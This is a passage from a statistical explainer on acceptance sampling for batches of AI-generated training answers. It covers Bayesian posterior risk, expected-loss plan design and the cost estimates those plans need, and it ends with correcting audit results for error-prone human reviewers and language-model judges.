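Brush found a similar result in 1986. In his example, 53% of the rejected batches conformed, which he wrote "should be shocking". *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability* argues in response that such a figure often results from an optimistic prior and doesn't necessarily make the plan inappropriate. In the running example, the figure is also high because of the chosen limit, since many rejected batches have rates between 1% and 5%. A data team that has to discard such batches could reasonably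 ask to have them re-examined under rules both sides agreed beforehand.

### Choosing a plan by its posterior risk

An auditor can also use the posterior risk to design the plan. *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability* first finds the smallest sample that would meet the risk limit if it contained no defects. It then sets the acceptance number to the most defects a sample of that size can contain and still meet the limit. If the training team tolerates a 5% posterior risk and uses a Beta(1, 49) prior, the plan is (10, 0). If the team inspects 132 pairs instead, it can accept the batch with up to four wrong answers under this prior, but only two under the uniform prior.

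The plan (10, 0) shows the danger of looking only at the posterior risk. It accepts a batch with 5% wrong answers 60% of the time, but its posterior risk is just under 5%, mainly because the prior treats such batches as rare. If the pipeline has become worse since the last audit, a sample of ten pairs will often miss the change, so the auditor still needs Hald's separate limit on the ordinary consumer's risk.

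Ajmal, Luca and Verwaeren (2024) extended the usual search for a sampling plan from two stated rates to Bayesian risks in *A Bayesian risk-based approach to the design of single-sampling plans for attributes*. They too found that a prior suggesting good quality leads to smaller samples and less stringent plans. When the prior suggested bad quality, the plan depended strongly on which risk they chose to limit.

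### Samples without a defect

A team may want to state with 95% probability that fewer than 1% of the answers are wrong. If the auditor finds no defects and the prior is Beta(1, b), only the first term of the binomial formula remains. The probability that the rate exceeds x is then (1 − x)^(n+b). Setting this to at most 5% gives the sample size:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-x)} - b$$

| Claim, with 95% probability | Uniform prior | Beta(1, 49) | Beta(1, 99) |
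|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5% wrong | 58 | 10 | 0 |
| Fewer than 1% wrong | 298 | 250 | 200 |
| Fewer than 0.1% wrong | 2,994 | 2,946 | 2,896 |

At three minutes a pair, supporting the 1% claim with a uniform prior takes about 15 hours of review, and supporting the 0.1% claim takes about 150. Using Beta(1, 99) instead reduces each sample by 98 pairs, which is a third of the work for the 1% claim but only 3% for the 0.1% claim. An ordinary audit history therefore does little to support claims about very rare defects. To reduce the sample for the 0.1% claim to 2,000 pairs, b would have to be about 995, but the ten past batches supported a b of only 49.

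The zero in the table means that, under Beta(1, 99), the probability that the rate is below 5% is already more than 99%. The team could make that claim without inspecting anything, but it would be reporting its prior rather than an audit of the batch.

The choice between supposedly neutral priors also matters. Beta(0.5, 0.5), the vague prior used as a safeguard in the mixture, requires about 190 pairs for the 1% claim, compared with 298 for the uniform prior. It requires fewer because it puts much more probability on defect rates close to zero, which are the rates a sample without defects supports. An auditor who bases a claim on such a sample should therefore name the prior.

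A test that allows no defects is also hard to pass. A batch with 0.5% wrong answers meets the 1% limit, but has only a 22% chance of showing no wrong answers in 298 pairs. Even at 0.1%, the chance is only 74%. If the auditor finds one wrong answer, she needs 472 pairs in total to support the same claim with a uniform prior.

### ISO plans for batches of 1,200

Göb and colleagues calculated the posterior risks of 19 plans from ISO 2859-1 for a batch of 1,200. They counted a batch as conforming if its defect rate was no higher than the plan's acceptance quality limit (AQL), the worst tolerable defect rate under the standard. For batches that only just pass, with exactly c defects in the sample, the posterior consumer's risk was high with and without specific prior information, and close to 100% for the plans with a large AQL and a small sample.

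For an AQL of 1%, the standard calls for a sample of 80 items and allows up to two defective ones. The batch conforms if it contains at most 12 defective items. With a uniform prior, the formula gives a 95% probability that a batch with two defective items in its sample does not conform. If the sample has no defective items, the probability is still 40%.

These figures are high largely because they use the AQL as the limit. ISO chooses its plans so that batches at the AQL usually pass, which requires allowing more defects than the AQL would predict. Two defects in 80 is 2.5%, well above the AQL of 1%. Similarly, three wrong answers in 132 give a 95% probability that the rate exceeds the good level of 1% but only a 10% probability that it exceeds 5%, so a posterior risk means little unless the auditor states the limit with it.

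The prior has a particularly strong effect when the limit is very strict. For an AQL of 0.04%, a batch of 1,200 conforms only if it has no defective items, and the plan requires a sample of 315 items with no defects. After such a sample, the probability that the batch conforms is 26% with a uniform prior and 75% with Beta(0.24, 78.12), the most optimistic prior that Göb and colleagues considered. They say in the text that they used this prior for the informed calculations, but the captions of several figures list Beta(0.57, 37.67), which would give 49%. Anyone who uses their results should recalculate them from the formulas.

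### When only the uninspected items matter

Sometimes the inspected items won't be used. Testing may destroy them, as when a laboratory germinates seeds, or a team might keep the generated answers it reviewed as a test set and train only on the rest.

Bernburg and Klauenberg (2025), in *Plans for Acceptance Sampling by Attributes When Observations Are Destructive*, show that the classical approach is hard to apply when inspected items are removed from the batch. The hypergeometric formula starts from a fixed number of defects in the whole batch, but the number left after inspection depends on how many the sample removed. The formula therefore can't give the risk of accepting a remainder with a stated defect rate. A posterior can directly describe the defects in the remainder.

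Bernburg and Klauenberg checked plans from ISO 2859-2, the standard for isolated batches, using a bad level of 2% and a uniform prior on the number of defective items. To accept a batch of 90, the standard requires a sample of 50 with no defects. One defective item among the other 40 is enough to reach the bad level, since one in 40 is 2.5%. The probability that all 40 are free of defects is (50 + 1)/(90 + 1), or 56%, so the posterior consumer's risk for the remainder is 44%, far above the 10% limit they set.

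Their own plans keep this risk to 10% and accept a batch only if the sample has no defects:

| Batch size | Inspection required |
|---|---|
| 50–98 | All but 5 items |
| 99–159 | All but 10 |
| 160–215 | All but 51 |
| 216–266 | All but 101 |
| 267–316 | All but 151 |
| 317–500 | 154 items |
| 501–1,200 | 132 items |

For the smaller batches, the table fixes the number of items left uninspected instead of the sample size. A batch of 160 needs 109 inspections, but a single sample size for every batch from 160 to 215 would have to be 194, which is more than most of those batches contain. Such plans are seldom worthwhile for very small batches of AI data, because a team that has to review 149 of 159 answers might as well review the other ten and use them all.

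Bernburg and Klauenberg also varied the prior. Raising *b* by 1 lowered the smallest batch size for which a plan worked by about one item, whereas raising *a* by 0.1 increased it by about ten. The choice of *a* therefore needs more care than the choice of *b*, especially when the limit is low.

### When a sample tells nothing about the rest

All these posteriors rely on the sample to provide information about the uninspected items. Alexander Mood showed in 1943 that it provides none if the auditor knows the process's defect rate exactly and the items are independent, because the number of defects in the sample is then independent of the number in the rest of the batch.

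The proof needs only the two formulas from the start of the subject. Let p be the known rate and let q = 1 − p. The probability that the whole batch contains y + r defects is binomial. Given that total, the probability that y of them fall in the sample is hypergeometric, and one can write it as

$$\frac{\binom{n}{y}\binom{M}{r}}{\binom{N}{y+r}}$$

Multiplying the two probabilities cancels the binomial coefficient for the whole batch:

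$$P(Y=y,\,R=r) = \binom{N}{y+r}p^{y+r}q^{N-y-r}\cdot\frac{\binom{n}{y}\binom{M}{r}}{\binom{N}{y+r}} = \left[\binom{n}{y}p^{y}q^{n-y}\right]\left[\binom{M}{r}p^{r}q^{M-r}\right]$$

The first bracket depends only on the sample and the second only on the rest, so Y and R are independent.

If the auditor knew that the process produced exactly 2% wrong answers, she would expect about 1,997 wrong answers among the 99,868 uninspected pairs, whether she had found none or ten in the sample. With a Beta(1, 49) prior, which has the same mean but leaves the rate uncertain, the sample changes her estimate of the rate, so she would expect about 549 after finding none and 6,036 after finding ten.

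The covariance between Y and R gives a more general rule. If D is the number of defects in the whole batch and μ is the mean defect rate, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(Y,R) = \frac{nM}{N(N-1)}\left[\operatorname{Var}(D) - N\mu(1-\mu)\right]$$

The term after the minus sign is the variance D would have if every batch came from a process with one constant error rate. When batches vary more than this, finding more wrong answers in the sample suggests there are more in the rest of the batch, and when they vary less, it suggests there are fewer. In the extreme case where every batch contains exactly 1,000 wrong answers, each one the auditor finds leaves one fewer in the rest.

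Allison and Ude raised the independence of sample and remainder in a 1991 article on the validity of sampling theory, and *The Validity of Sampling Theory ... A Response* accused them of drawing wrong inferences from earlier work. Mood's result does not make sampling useless in general, because an auditor rarely knows the defect rate exactly. In the running example's ten past audits, the counts varied almost five times as much as expected under a constant rate, so a new sample should be informative about the rest of its batch.

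For a process with a constant, known and satisfactory defect rate, Hald concludes that if there were no outlier batches, the producer should accept everything without inspection. The only reason to sample such a process is that it might have gone wrong without anyone noticing.

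## Choosing the plan that minimises expected loss

An auditor who starts with a Beta(1, 49) prior and finds three wrong answers in 132 puts the probability that the batch's error rate exceeds the 5% limit at 1.8%. Whether the team should accept that risk depends on the value of a good batch, the damage a bad one would do and the cost of further inspection. Rough estimates of these are enough for the team to look for the sample size and acceptance number with the lowest expected loss.

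### Benefit, damage and inspection cost

*Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Utility Functions* uses three quantities. B is the benefit of one good item in an accepted batch, D is the damage from one defective item in an accepted batch, and C is the cost of inspecting one item. (D no longer stands for the number of defective items, which is now K.) For a batch of N items and a sample of n, the loss is

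$$L = \begin{cases} DK - BN + Cn & \text{if the team accepts the batch} \\ Cn & \text{if it rejects the batch} \end{cases}$$

A negative loss is a gain. The formula includes the benefit B for every accepted item, even defective ones, so D has to cover the lost benefit as well as any further harm. If a wrong answer is useless but harmless, D equals B. In the paper's simplest example, a retailer has 2,000 apples and would make €880 if all of them sold, or €0.44 an apple. She loses €80 by throwing away 100 blemished ones, or €0.80 each, so D is about 1.8B.

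The general model is older. Thyregod's *Bayesian Single Sampling Acceptance Plans for Finite Lot Sizes* (1971) credits it to Guthrie and Johns, who in 1959 worked out approximations to the best plan for large batches. Their costs were linear. Inspecting, accepting and rejecting an item each had a basic cost, plus an extra cost if the item was defective, which made six costs per item. Later writers added three fixed costs per batch. Values for B, D and C are much easier to supply, but the version that uses them treats a rejected batch as worthless.

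A rejected batch still has value if the team checks every item and repairs the defective ones. Satō (1977) analyses this case in *Separated Effects of a Cost Function and a Prior Distribution*. Accepting and rejecting then cost the same at a defect rate of C/(A − r), where A is the cost of letting a defective item through and r is the cost of repairing it. Generated data is often not worth repairing. If reviewing a pair costs five times what a correct pair is worth, deleting a bad batch is better than repairing it.

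### The rule for accepting

Suppose the auditor has found y wrong answers, and the mean of her posterior is m. If she accepts, she expects a loss of N(Dm − B) + Cn. If she rejects, the loss is Cn. She has already paid for the inspection, so it drops out of the comparison, and she should accept if

$$m \le \frac{B}{D}$$

The ratio B/D is the break-even defect rate. If a wrong answer does ten times as much damage as a correct one does good, the break-even rate is 10%. The rule uses only the posterior mean because the loss is proportional to the number of defects. The rule would need to change if the damage were not proportional.

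With a Beta(a, b) prior the posterior mean is (a + y)/(a + b + n), so the acceptance number is the largest whole number that satisfies

$$c \le (a+b+n)\frac{B}{D} - a$$

The sample size now determines the acceptance number, and the team has only n left to choose. To compare sample sizes, it averages the loss over all the results a sample could give. This average is the Bayes risk of the plan:

$$r(n,c) = Cn + N\sum_{y=0}^{c} P(Y=y)\,(D\,m_y - B)$$

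Here P(Y = y) is the prior probability of finding y defects, and m_y is the posterior mean after finding y defects. A computer can now try every n quickly. This was harder in the 1970s, when *A Bayesian Algorithm for Determining Optimal Single Sample Acceptance Plans* (Moskowitz and Berry, 1976) presented a procedure for finding the plan that minimises expected loss with little computation.

### What a sample of 175 is worth

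The main example in *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Utility Functions* has a batch of 100,000, a Beta(1, 9) prior, D = 10B and C = 5B. It fits the generated question-and-answer pairs if the team training the model has the sceptical prior with a mean of 10%. At $40 an hour, a three-minute review costs $2 (C), so a correct pair would be worth $0.40 (B) and a wrong one would do $4 of damage (D).

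The prior mean equals the break-even rate, so without a sample, accepting and rejecting the batch both have an expected gain of zero. The best plan is n = 175 and c = 17, with an expected gain of 33,043B, or about $13,200. All of this gain comes from using the sample to help separate good batches from bad ones.

If the team could learn the defect rate for free, it would accept exactly those batches below 10%. With f as the prior density, its expected gain would be

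$$N\int_0^{B/D}(B-Dx)\,f(x)\,dx \approx 34{,}868B$$

The plan's regret is the difference between the two gains, about 1,825B. The 175 inspections account for 875B of this, and the expected loss from wrong decisions accounts for about 950B. In places, the paper misprints the regret as 33,043B and the largest possible gain as 30,457B.

Inspecting one more pair sometimes has no value. After nine pairs, the team accepts only if all nine are correct. A tenth pair can bring the posterior mean to exactly 10%, where accepting and rejecting are equally good, but it can't make reversing the decision strictly better. Inspecting it therefore costs 5B without improving the decision. Thyregod's tables, which use a different prior, also show sample sizes at which one more inspection doesn't improve the decision.

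### Accepting 90% of the value

The paper proposes the smallest sample that keeps at least 90% of the greatest possible gain, rather than the plan that achieves the greatest gain. Here the proposed plan is n = 27 and c = 2, which is worth 29,759B. The paper says that reducing the sample size in this way has a negligible effect on utility.

By the paper's own measure, the smaller sample is worse. It saves 148 inspections, worth 740B, but raises the expected cost of wrong decisions by about 4,020B, so regret almost triples to 5,108B. Accepting a batch with 5% wrong answers brings a gain of 50,000B, but the plan (27, 2) rejects 15% of such batches, compared with fewer than 1% under the plan (175, 17).

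A more moderate cut, to n = 85 with c = 8, gives a gain of 32,579B, which is 98.6% of the maximum, with less than half the inspection needed to reach that maximum. The team might still choose a sample of 27 if its reviewers have no more time, but then C is too low, because it should include the value of the other work they would have to drop to inspect more.

The 90% rule also affects the ready-made plans in the paper's tables, so anyone who uses one gives up as much as a tenth of the value. For example, for a batch of 100,000 with D = 30B and C = 5B, the tables give n = 33 and c = 1 for a team that recently tested 20 items and found no defects.

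Splitting the inspection into stages may not gain much either. *An Investigation of Cost Ratios for Use with a Modified Guthrie-Johns Model* (Keats, 1983) reports a study by Chen in which the best double-sampling plans were only one to two percent more efficient than the best single-sampling plans.

### How the best sample grows with the batch

The sample size that minimises cost grows with the batch, because a wrong decision about a larger batch does more damage while inspecting each item still costs the same. Thyregod proved that the best sample size never needs to fall as the batch grows. If the team instead fixes two risks in advance, the sample size hardly depends on batch size.

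Hald worked out how fast it grows. In the unrestricted Bayesian plan with a continuous prior, such as a beta distribution, the best n is proportional to the square root of N. The reason is that a sample of n estimates the defect rate with an error of about 1/√n. The team is likely to decide wrongly only if the true rate is within about that distance of the break-even rate, and the probability of this is also proportional to 1/√n. The damage per item from such a mistake is proportional to the same distance. The expected cost of wrong decisions therefore falls in proportion to N/n, while inspection costs Cn. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives approximately

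$$n \approx \sqrt{\frac{N\,D\,f(p_b)\,p_b(1-p_b)}{2C}}, \qquad p_b=\frac{B}{D}$$

In the published case this comes to 187. Subtracting 10 for the information already in the prior gives 177, very close to the exact answer of 175. With the same prior and costs, the best plans for other batch sizes are:

| Batch size | Best plan | Share of the batch inspected |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | (14, 1) | 1.4% |
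| 10,000 | (55, 5) | 0.55% |
| 100,000 | (175, 17) | 0.18% |
| 1,000,000 | n about 580 | 0.06% |

The sample size n grows much more slowly with the batch size N if the process normally runs at one known defect rate and the team inspects only to catch exceptions. Hald (1964), in *Single Sampling Inspection Plans with Specified Acceptance Probability and Minimum Average Costs*, fixes the consumer's risk at 10% and minimises the cost for normal batches. With a normal rate of 1%, a bad level of 5%, and rejected batches checked in full at the same cost per item as the sample, the plans are (132, 3) for a batch of 1,000, (234, 7) for 10,000 and (306, 10) for 100,000. The chance of wrongly rejecting a normal batch falls exponentially as n rises, so n only needs to grow with the logarithm of N.

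These plans depend almost entirely on the batch size multiplied by the relative cost of rejection. If checking the rest of a rejected batch costs half as much per item as checking the sample, a batch of 1,000 items has the same plan as a batch of 500, which is (105, 2).

If ordinary batches vary continuously and the team still fixes the consumer's risk, n grows in proportion to N^(2/3), the fastest of the three rates. To keep that risk fixed, the team must reject many batches that are slightly better than the bad level, and the resulting loss falls only in proportion to 1/√n.

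The choice between these models matters more as batches grow. In one of Hald's examples, which resembles the pipeline behind the 100,000 pairs, batches average 1.75% defects and one in twenty exceeds the bad level of 5%. For batches of 200 to 4,000 items, the plan for a constant rate has regret at most about 6% above the minimum. For batches of 40,000, its regret is about 23% above the minimum.

### When inspection isn't worth paying for

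The team should compare the best sampling plan with two options that need no sample, accepting everything and rejecting everything. Accepting everything is worth N(B − Dμ), where μ is the prior mean, and rejecting everything is worth zero.

With D = 10B and C = 5B, suppose the team uses the prior Beta(1, 49) from its ten past audits instead of Beta(1, 9). Accepting the 100,000 pairs uninspected is then worth 80,000B on average. Perfect knowledge of the defect rate would raise this by only 103B, about the cost of 20 inspections. Since 20 inspections provide far less than perfect knowledge, the best plan is to accept the batch without inspecting any pairs.

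Rejecting a batch without inspection is best when even a defect-free sample would have to be unreasonably expensive to change the decision. For example, in a batch of 1,000 pairs with the prior Beta(1, 9) and D = 100B, the break-even defect rate is 1%. The posterior mean cannot fall to 1% until the auditor has seen 90 correct pairs in a row. Inspecting those pairs would cost 450B, while knowing the exact defect rate would be worth only 44B.

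Inspection can be worthwhile for a large batch but not for a smaller one. The tables in *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Utility Functions* use a mixture prior and include a case where two of 100 recently tested items were defective, D = 100B and C = 5B. In this case, the best plan is to reject a batch of 1,000 or 10,000 items without testing it, but to inspect 186 items from a batch of 100,000 and accept the batch if none of them is defective.

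The paper therefore suggests that a producer facing rejection could offer a larger batch, lower the price or develop a cheaper test. For AI data, a larger batch helps only if the added items come from the same process. This condition doesn't apply to lowering the price or finding a quicker way to review answers.

### Paying for protection against outliers

Accepting every batch uninspected would be sensible if the prior were certain to stay correct, but if someone breaks a filter in the pipeline, the team will have no sample to reveal it. Hald's 1964 paper lists the lack of a running check among the reasons few people used the Bayesian method, along with the difficulty of obtaining exact priors and costs. Hald therefore adds a constraint, such as a maximum consumer's risk, and minimises cost among the plans that satisfy it.

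In one of his examples, for a batch of 500, the unrestricted plan (30, 1) has a consumer's risk of about 30%. Bringing the risk below 10% changes the plan to (48, 1) and raises the average cost, measured in inspections, from 61.3 to 73.0.

The constraint has to suit the break-even rate, which is 10% when D = 10B. Suppose the prior is Beta(1, 49) and the team insists on the plan (132, 3), which has a 10% chance of accepting a batch with 5% wrong answers. The expected loss is then about 17,000B higher than if the team accepted every batch. The plan rejects 28% of batches, and almost all of those have error rates below 10%, so they would have been worth using.

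If the team is worried about broken filters, it can set the limit at an error rate that would do serious damage. The plan (57, 7) has a 9% chance of accepting a batch in which 20% of the answers are wrong, and it costs about 320B, mostly for inspection. Accepting such a batch would lose 100,000B, so the plan reduces expected loss if more than about one batch in 280 is an outlier of this kind. A limit of 5% makes sense only if D is at least 20B.

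### Fixed risks or uncertain costs

Hald objected to the customary risks of 5% and 10% because they ignore the size of the batch. Brown and Rutemiller, in *A Cost Analysis of Sampling Inspection Under Military Standard 105D*, give a formula that shows how much this can matter. If rejection means checking every remaining item, the expected number of inspections for a batch is

$$n + (N-n)\,P(\text{reject})$$

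The plan (132, 3) rejects 4.4% of batches of 100,000 pairs in which exactly 1% of the answers are wrong. Including the full checks of rejected batches, it requires about 4,550 reviews per batch on average, or 228 hours. Hald's plan for this batch size, (306, 10), rejects only about three in 10,000 such batches and requires about 340 reviews on average, or 17 hours. The larger sample therefore saves more than 200 hours per batch on average, while both plans keep the consumer's risk at about 10%.

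Even the plan (306, 10) keeps the consumer's risk fixed. Hald (1964) warns against this for large batches, because the expected damage from a fixed risk grows in proportion to batch size. He recommends choosing a defect rate between the good and bad levels at which a batch has a 50% chance of being accepted. The risks of accepting a bad batch and rejecting a good one then both shrink as the batch and the sample grow.

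Industry was not persuaded to choose plans by minimising expected loss. Brown and Rutemiller cite an estimate that more than 13,000 industrial plants used Military Standard 105D, whose plans do not minimise cost. Keats, who favoured cost-based plans, blamed the difficulty of obtaining the cost figures. The better models required up to nine, and companies could measure only a few accurately.

This objection is serious, but it also applies to fixed risks. Keats notes that people who choose a 5% or 10% risk are often roughly estimating the same costs in their heads. Someone who calls 5% wrong answers "bad" has already judged the damage, but hasn't stated that judgement in a form others can check.

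Keats suggests asking for ratios. People who can't agree on the dollar value of a defect may still agree that it cancels the benefit of about 20 good items. The three-cost model needs only two ratios, D/B and C/B, and after the sample is inspected, the decision depends only on D/B.

If the producer can't estimate the cost of the goodwill it would lose by delivering bad batches, Hald's 1964 paper suggests leaving that cost out and limiting the consumer's risk to a fixed level instead. The team still uses the costs it can measure to choose the plan.

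### Estimating the costs for training data

The inspection cost C is the easiest to find. It is the reviewer's time per pair, including time spent settling disagreements. The audit's setup cost is separate because it is the same for any sample size. The team should subtract it when deciding whether to inspect at all.

The benefit B is what the team would lose per good pair by rejecting the batch. When a benefit is hard to quantify, *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Utility Functions* suggests using the purchase price as a rule of thumb. This may work for labels bought from a vendor. Generated pairs may cost a cent each. If the team can replace a rejected batch overnight with one of similar quality, B is little more than that cent. If each review costs $2, C would then be about 200B, and large samples would seldom be worthwhile. If rejection would delay a training run, B should include the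 cost of the delay.

The damage D is the hardest to estimate directly, but the team can try to measure the break-even rate instead. It trains several small models, one without the batch and the others with versions containing different shares of deliberately wrong answers. If the batch stops improving results at about 8% wrong answers, D is about 12.5B. This takes computing time, and a large model may react differently from a small one. Planted errors may also do more or less harm than natural ones.

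*Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Utility Functions* offers a shortcut that sets D/B to one divided by the prior mean, so an expected defect rate of 10% gives D = 10B. This shortcut should be avoided because the damage from a wrong answer does not depend on how many wrong answers the team expects. It also makes every batch worth zero before inspection, and it contradicts the paper's own apple example, in which the retailer breaks even at 55% blemished apples, not 10%.

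### Estimating the costs for released outputs

For answers that people will read and act on, the team can calculate D by multiplying the cost of each possible consequence of a wrong answer by its probability and adding the results. The paper does this for packaged meat at a border. It assumes that one defective package in three causes food poisoning, and that each case costs society 300B through three days of sick leave, which gives D = 100B.

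Suppose the 100,000 answers will appear on a company's help pages, and each correct one saves $0.50 in staff time. A wrong answer loses that saving. If 2% of wrong answers also lead to a complaint that costs $100 to resolve, complaints add an average of $2 per wrong answer. D is then $2.50, or 5B, and the company breaks even when 20% of the answers are wrong.

Now suppose that one wrong answer in 1,000 causes a loss of $50,000, perhaps because a customer followed bad advice about a contract. This raises the average damage, D, by $50 to $52.50, or 105B, and the break-even rate falls below 1%. The decision may therefore depend on a rare event whose probability nobody knows to within a factor of ten. In that case it is better to set a separate limit for dangerous answers and calculate D only for ordinary mistakes.

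The best sample size also depends on how many of the answers people read. If they read only a tenth, B and D both fall to a tenth of their values, so the break-even rate stays the same. But reviewing an answer costs as much as before, so the best sample size shrinks to roughly a third. A company that knows which answers people read most could audit those as a separate batch.

### How much the damage estimate matters

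Satō compared how the prior and the damage affect the best plan for a batch of 100, with full checking after rejection. Changing the prior from Beta(1, 7) to Beta(1, 9) moved the best plan from (41, 8) to (29, 6) and lowered the expected cost from 4,066 to 3,443 yen. Raising the damage from 34 to 38 yen moved the best plan only from (31, 7) to (38, 7) and raised the expected cost from 3,596 to 3,855 yen. Satō concluded that the prior had the larger effect in this situation. But Satō varied the damage by only 12%, while a team estimating the harm from a wrong training answer could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

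The next table covers a wider range for the 100,000 pairs, with the prior Beta(1, 49) and C = 5B. Sample sizes are rounded to the nearest five, which hardly affects the gain:

| Damage D | Break-even rate | Gain from accepting uninspected | Best plan | Gain from the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10B | 10% | 80,000B | Accept uninspected | 80,000B |
| 20B | 5% | 60,000B | (140, 8) | 61,400B |
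| 30B | 3.3% | 40,000B | (265, 9) | 48,200B |
| 50B | 2% | 0 | (375, 7) | 32,400B |
| 100B | 1% | −100,000B | (500, 4) | 15,800B |

As D rises, the sample grows and the acceptance rule becomes stricter. The plan for 20B allows almost 6% wrong answers in the sample, while the plan for 100B allows less than 1%. The stricter rule matters more than the larger sample. Halving the sample in the published case raised the expected loss by less than 500B, because the team adjusted the acceptance number to match. Planning for D = 20B when the truth is 50B raises the expected loss by about 18,500B compared with the best plan. Planning for 50B when the truth is 20B raises it by about 11,800B, so underestimating the damage is worse in this example.

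A team that is unsure about D should use the average of its estimates, weighted by their probabilities, as long as its uncertainty about D is unrelated to the defect rate. The loss is proportional to D, so an equal chance of 20B and 80B leads to the same plan as a known value of 50B. High estimates affect this average more than they would affect a typical or "most likely" figure.

After the inspection, the auditor can calculate the value of D at which the decision changes. With a Beta(1, 49) prior and three wrong answers in 132, the posterior mean is 4/182, or 2.2%, so the team should use the batch if a wrong answer does less than about 45 times as much harm as a correct one does good. People who cannot agree on an exact figure for D may still agree on whether it is above or below 45.

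## Correcting for reviewers and model judges that make mistakes

All the plans so far treat the reviewer's verdict on each pair as correct, but reviewers pass some wrong answers and flag some correct ones. When defects are rare, false alarms can outnumber real defects, so the auditor has to know how often her reviewers make each mistake.

### The apparent defect rate

A reviewer may be a person or a language model, which is usually called a judge. The reviewer's sensitivity (Se), also called recall, is the probability of flagging a defective item. Specificity (Sp) is the probability of passing a sound item. Many papers on judges treat a correct answer as the "positive" result, which swaps the meanings of the two terms.

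If the true defect rate is θ, the flagged items consist of the defects that the reviewer catches and the sound items that she flags by mistake. The apparent defect rate is therefore

$$p = \theta\,\text{Se} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{Sp})$$

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97% reviews a batch with 1% wrong answers. It correctly flags 0.8% of the pairs and wrongly flags 2.97%, so the apparent rate is 3.8%, and almost four flags in five are false alarms. The plan (132, 3) then behaves quite differently:

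| True defect rate | Apparent rate | Acceptance with a perfect reviewer | Acceptance with this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 100% | 44% |
| 1% | 3.8% | 95.6% | 26% |
| 3% | 5.3% | 43.8% | 8% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 9.9% | 2% |

The plan rejects most good batches, including more than half of the batches with no wrong answers. Low sensitivity makes the plan accept more bad batches instead. A reviewer who never raises a false alarm but misses half the wrong answers would accept a batch with 5% wrong answers 58% of the time.

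Errors by careful human reviewers also affect the result. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% would see an apparent rate of 1.9% in the good batch, and the batch would pass 76% of the time.

### Correcting the estimate or the plan

Solving the equation for θ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

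If the judge flags 5 of 132 pairs, the apparent rate is 3.8% and the corrected rate is 1.0%. If it flags only 3, the corrected rate is −0.9%, an impossible value that auditors usually report as zero. With this judge, every sample that passes the plan (132, 3) gives a negative estimate, because it has fewer flags than expected false alarms.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 0.77 here. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth. The correction multiplies any error in the apparent rate by 1/J, so *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking J before trusting a corrected rate.

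The auditor can also leave the count uncorrected and change the sampling plan. For this judge, the good and bad levels of 1% and 5% become apparent rates of 3.8% and 6.9%. The usual search then gives a sample of about 440 pairs with an acceptance number of 23. The sample more than triples because the bad rate is now only 1.8 times the good one, rather than 5 times.

A model can judge 440 pairs cheaply, but the plan works only if the model's specificity is actually 97%. At 96%, the plan rejects about 28% of good batches, and at 98% it accepts about 31% of batches with 5% wrong answers.

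### Why more judging doesn't help

Only human checks can reveal the judge's error rates, and those checks are themselves a sample. Suppose the judge reviews M pairs, and people separately check m₁ wrong answers and m₀ correct ones to measure its sensitivity and specificity. In the notation used here, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

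$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{M}+\frac{\theta^2\,\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2\,\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0}\right]$$

Judging more pairs shrinks only the first term. If people check 1,000 random pairs and the true rate is 1%, the 95% margins are:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Judge reviews 1,000 pairs | ±2.1 points |
| Judge reviews 10,000 pairs | ±1.5 points |
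| Judge reviews 100,000 pairs | ±1.4 points |
| No judge, only the 1,000 human checks | ±0.6 points |

The last row may be surprising. When people checked 1,000 random pairs to calibrate the judge, they also counted how many were wrong, but the Rogan–Gladen estimate doesn't use that count. By Choi and colleagues' formula, using this judge takes about five times as many human checks as a direct audit of the same precision, even with the best split of checks between wrong and correct answers.

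Specificity matters most when defects are rare. A one-point error in specificity moves the corrected rate by about 1.3 points, which is more than the good level itself. To measure a specificity of 97% to within one point, with 95% confidence, people must check about 1,120 correct pairs, which takes 56 hours. Measuring it to within half a point requires about 4,470 pairs.

Correct pairs are easy to find, but at a 1% defect rate a team would have to check about 10,000 random pairs to collect 100 wrong answers for measuring sensitivity. An error of ten percentage points in the estimated sensitivity changes the corrected defect rate by only about 0.13 points in a good batch, but by 0.65 points in a batch with 5% wrong answers.

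### Putting priors on the judge's errors

The Bayesian version treats θ, Se and Sp as three unknowns, each with a prior. If the judge flags y of n pairs, the joint posterior is proportional to

$$f(\theta)\,g(\text{Se})\,h(\text{Sp})\;p^{\,y}(1-p)^{\,n-y}$$

where p is the apparent rate from before. Human checks enter through g and h. As *Bayesian sample size determination for diagnostic accuracy studies* (2021) explains, a beta distribution for specificity gains one count in its first parameter for each sound item the test passes and one in its second for each it wrongly flags. There is no simple formula for the posterior of θ, so software calculates it numerically. It can never be negative, which solves the problem of impossible estimates.

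Suppose the judge reviews all 100,000 pairs and flags 3,770. The prior for the defect rate is Beta(1, 49), and for simplicity the auditor treats the judge's 80% sensitivity as known. Before any judging, the probability that more than 2% of the answers are wrong is 37%. If the judge wrongly flagged three of 100 pairs that people had checked and found correct, the probability falls to 18%. With 30 false alarms in 1,000 correct pairs, it falls to about 3%. A direct check of 1,000 random pairs that found ten wrong answers would bring it below 1%.

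The defect rate in this example is at most 4.7%, even if every flag is right, because the judge catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 3.77% of the pairs. An auditor who is sure of the sensitivity can therefore sometimes rule out a bad batch without knowing the specificity.

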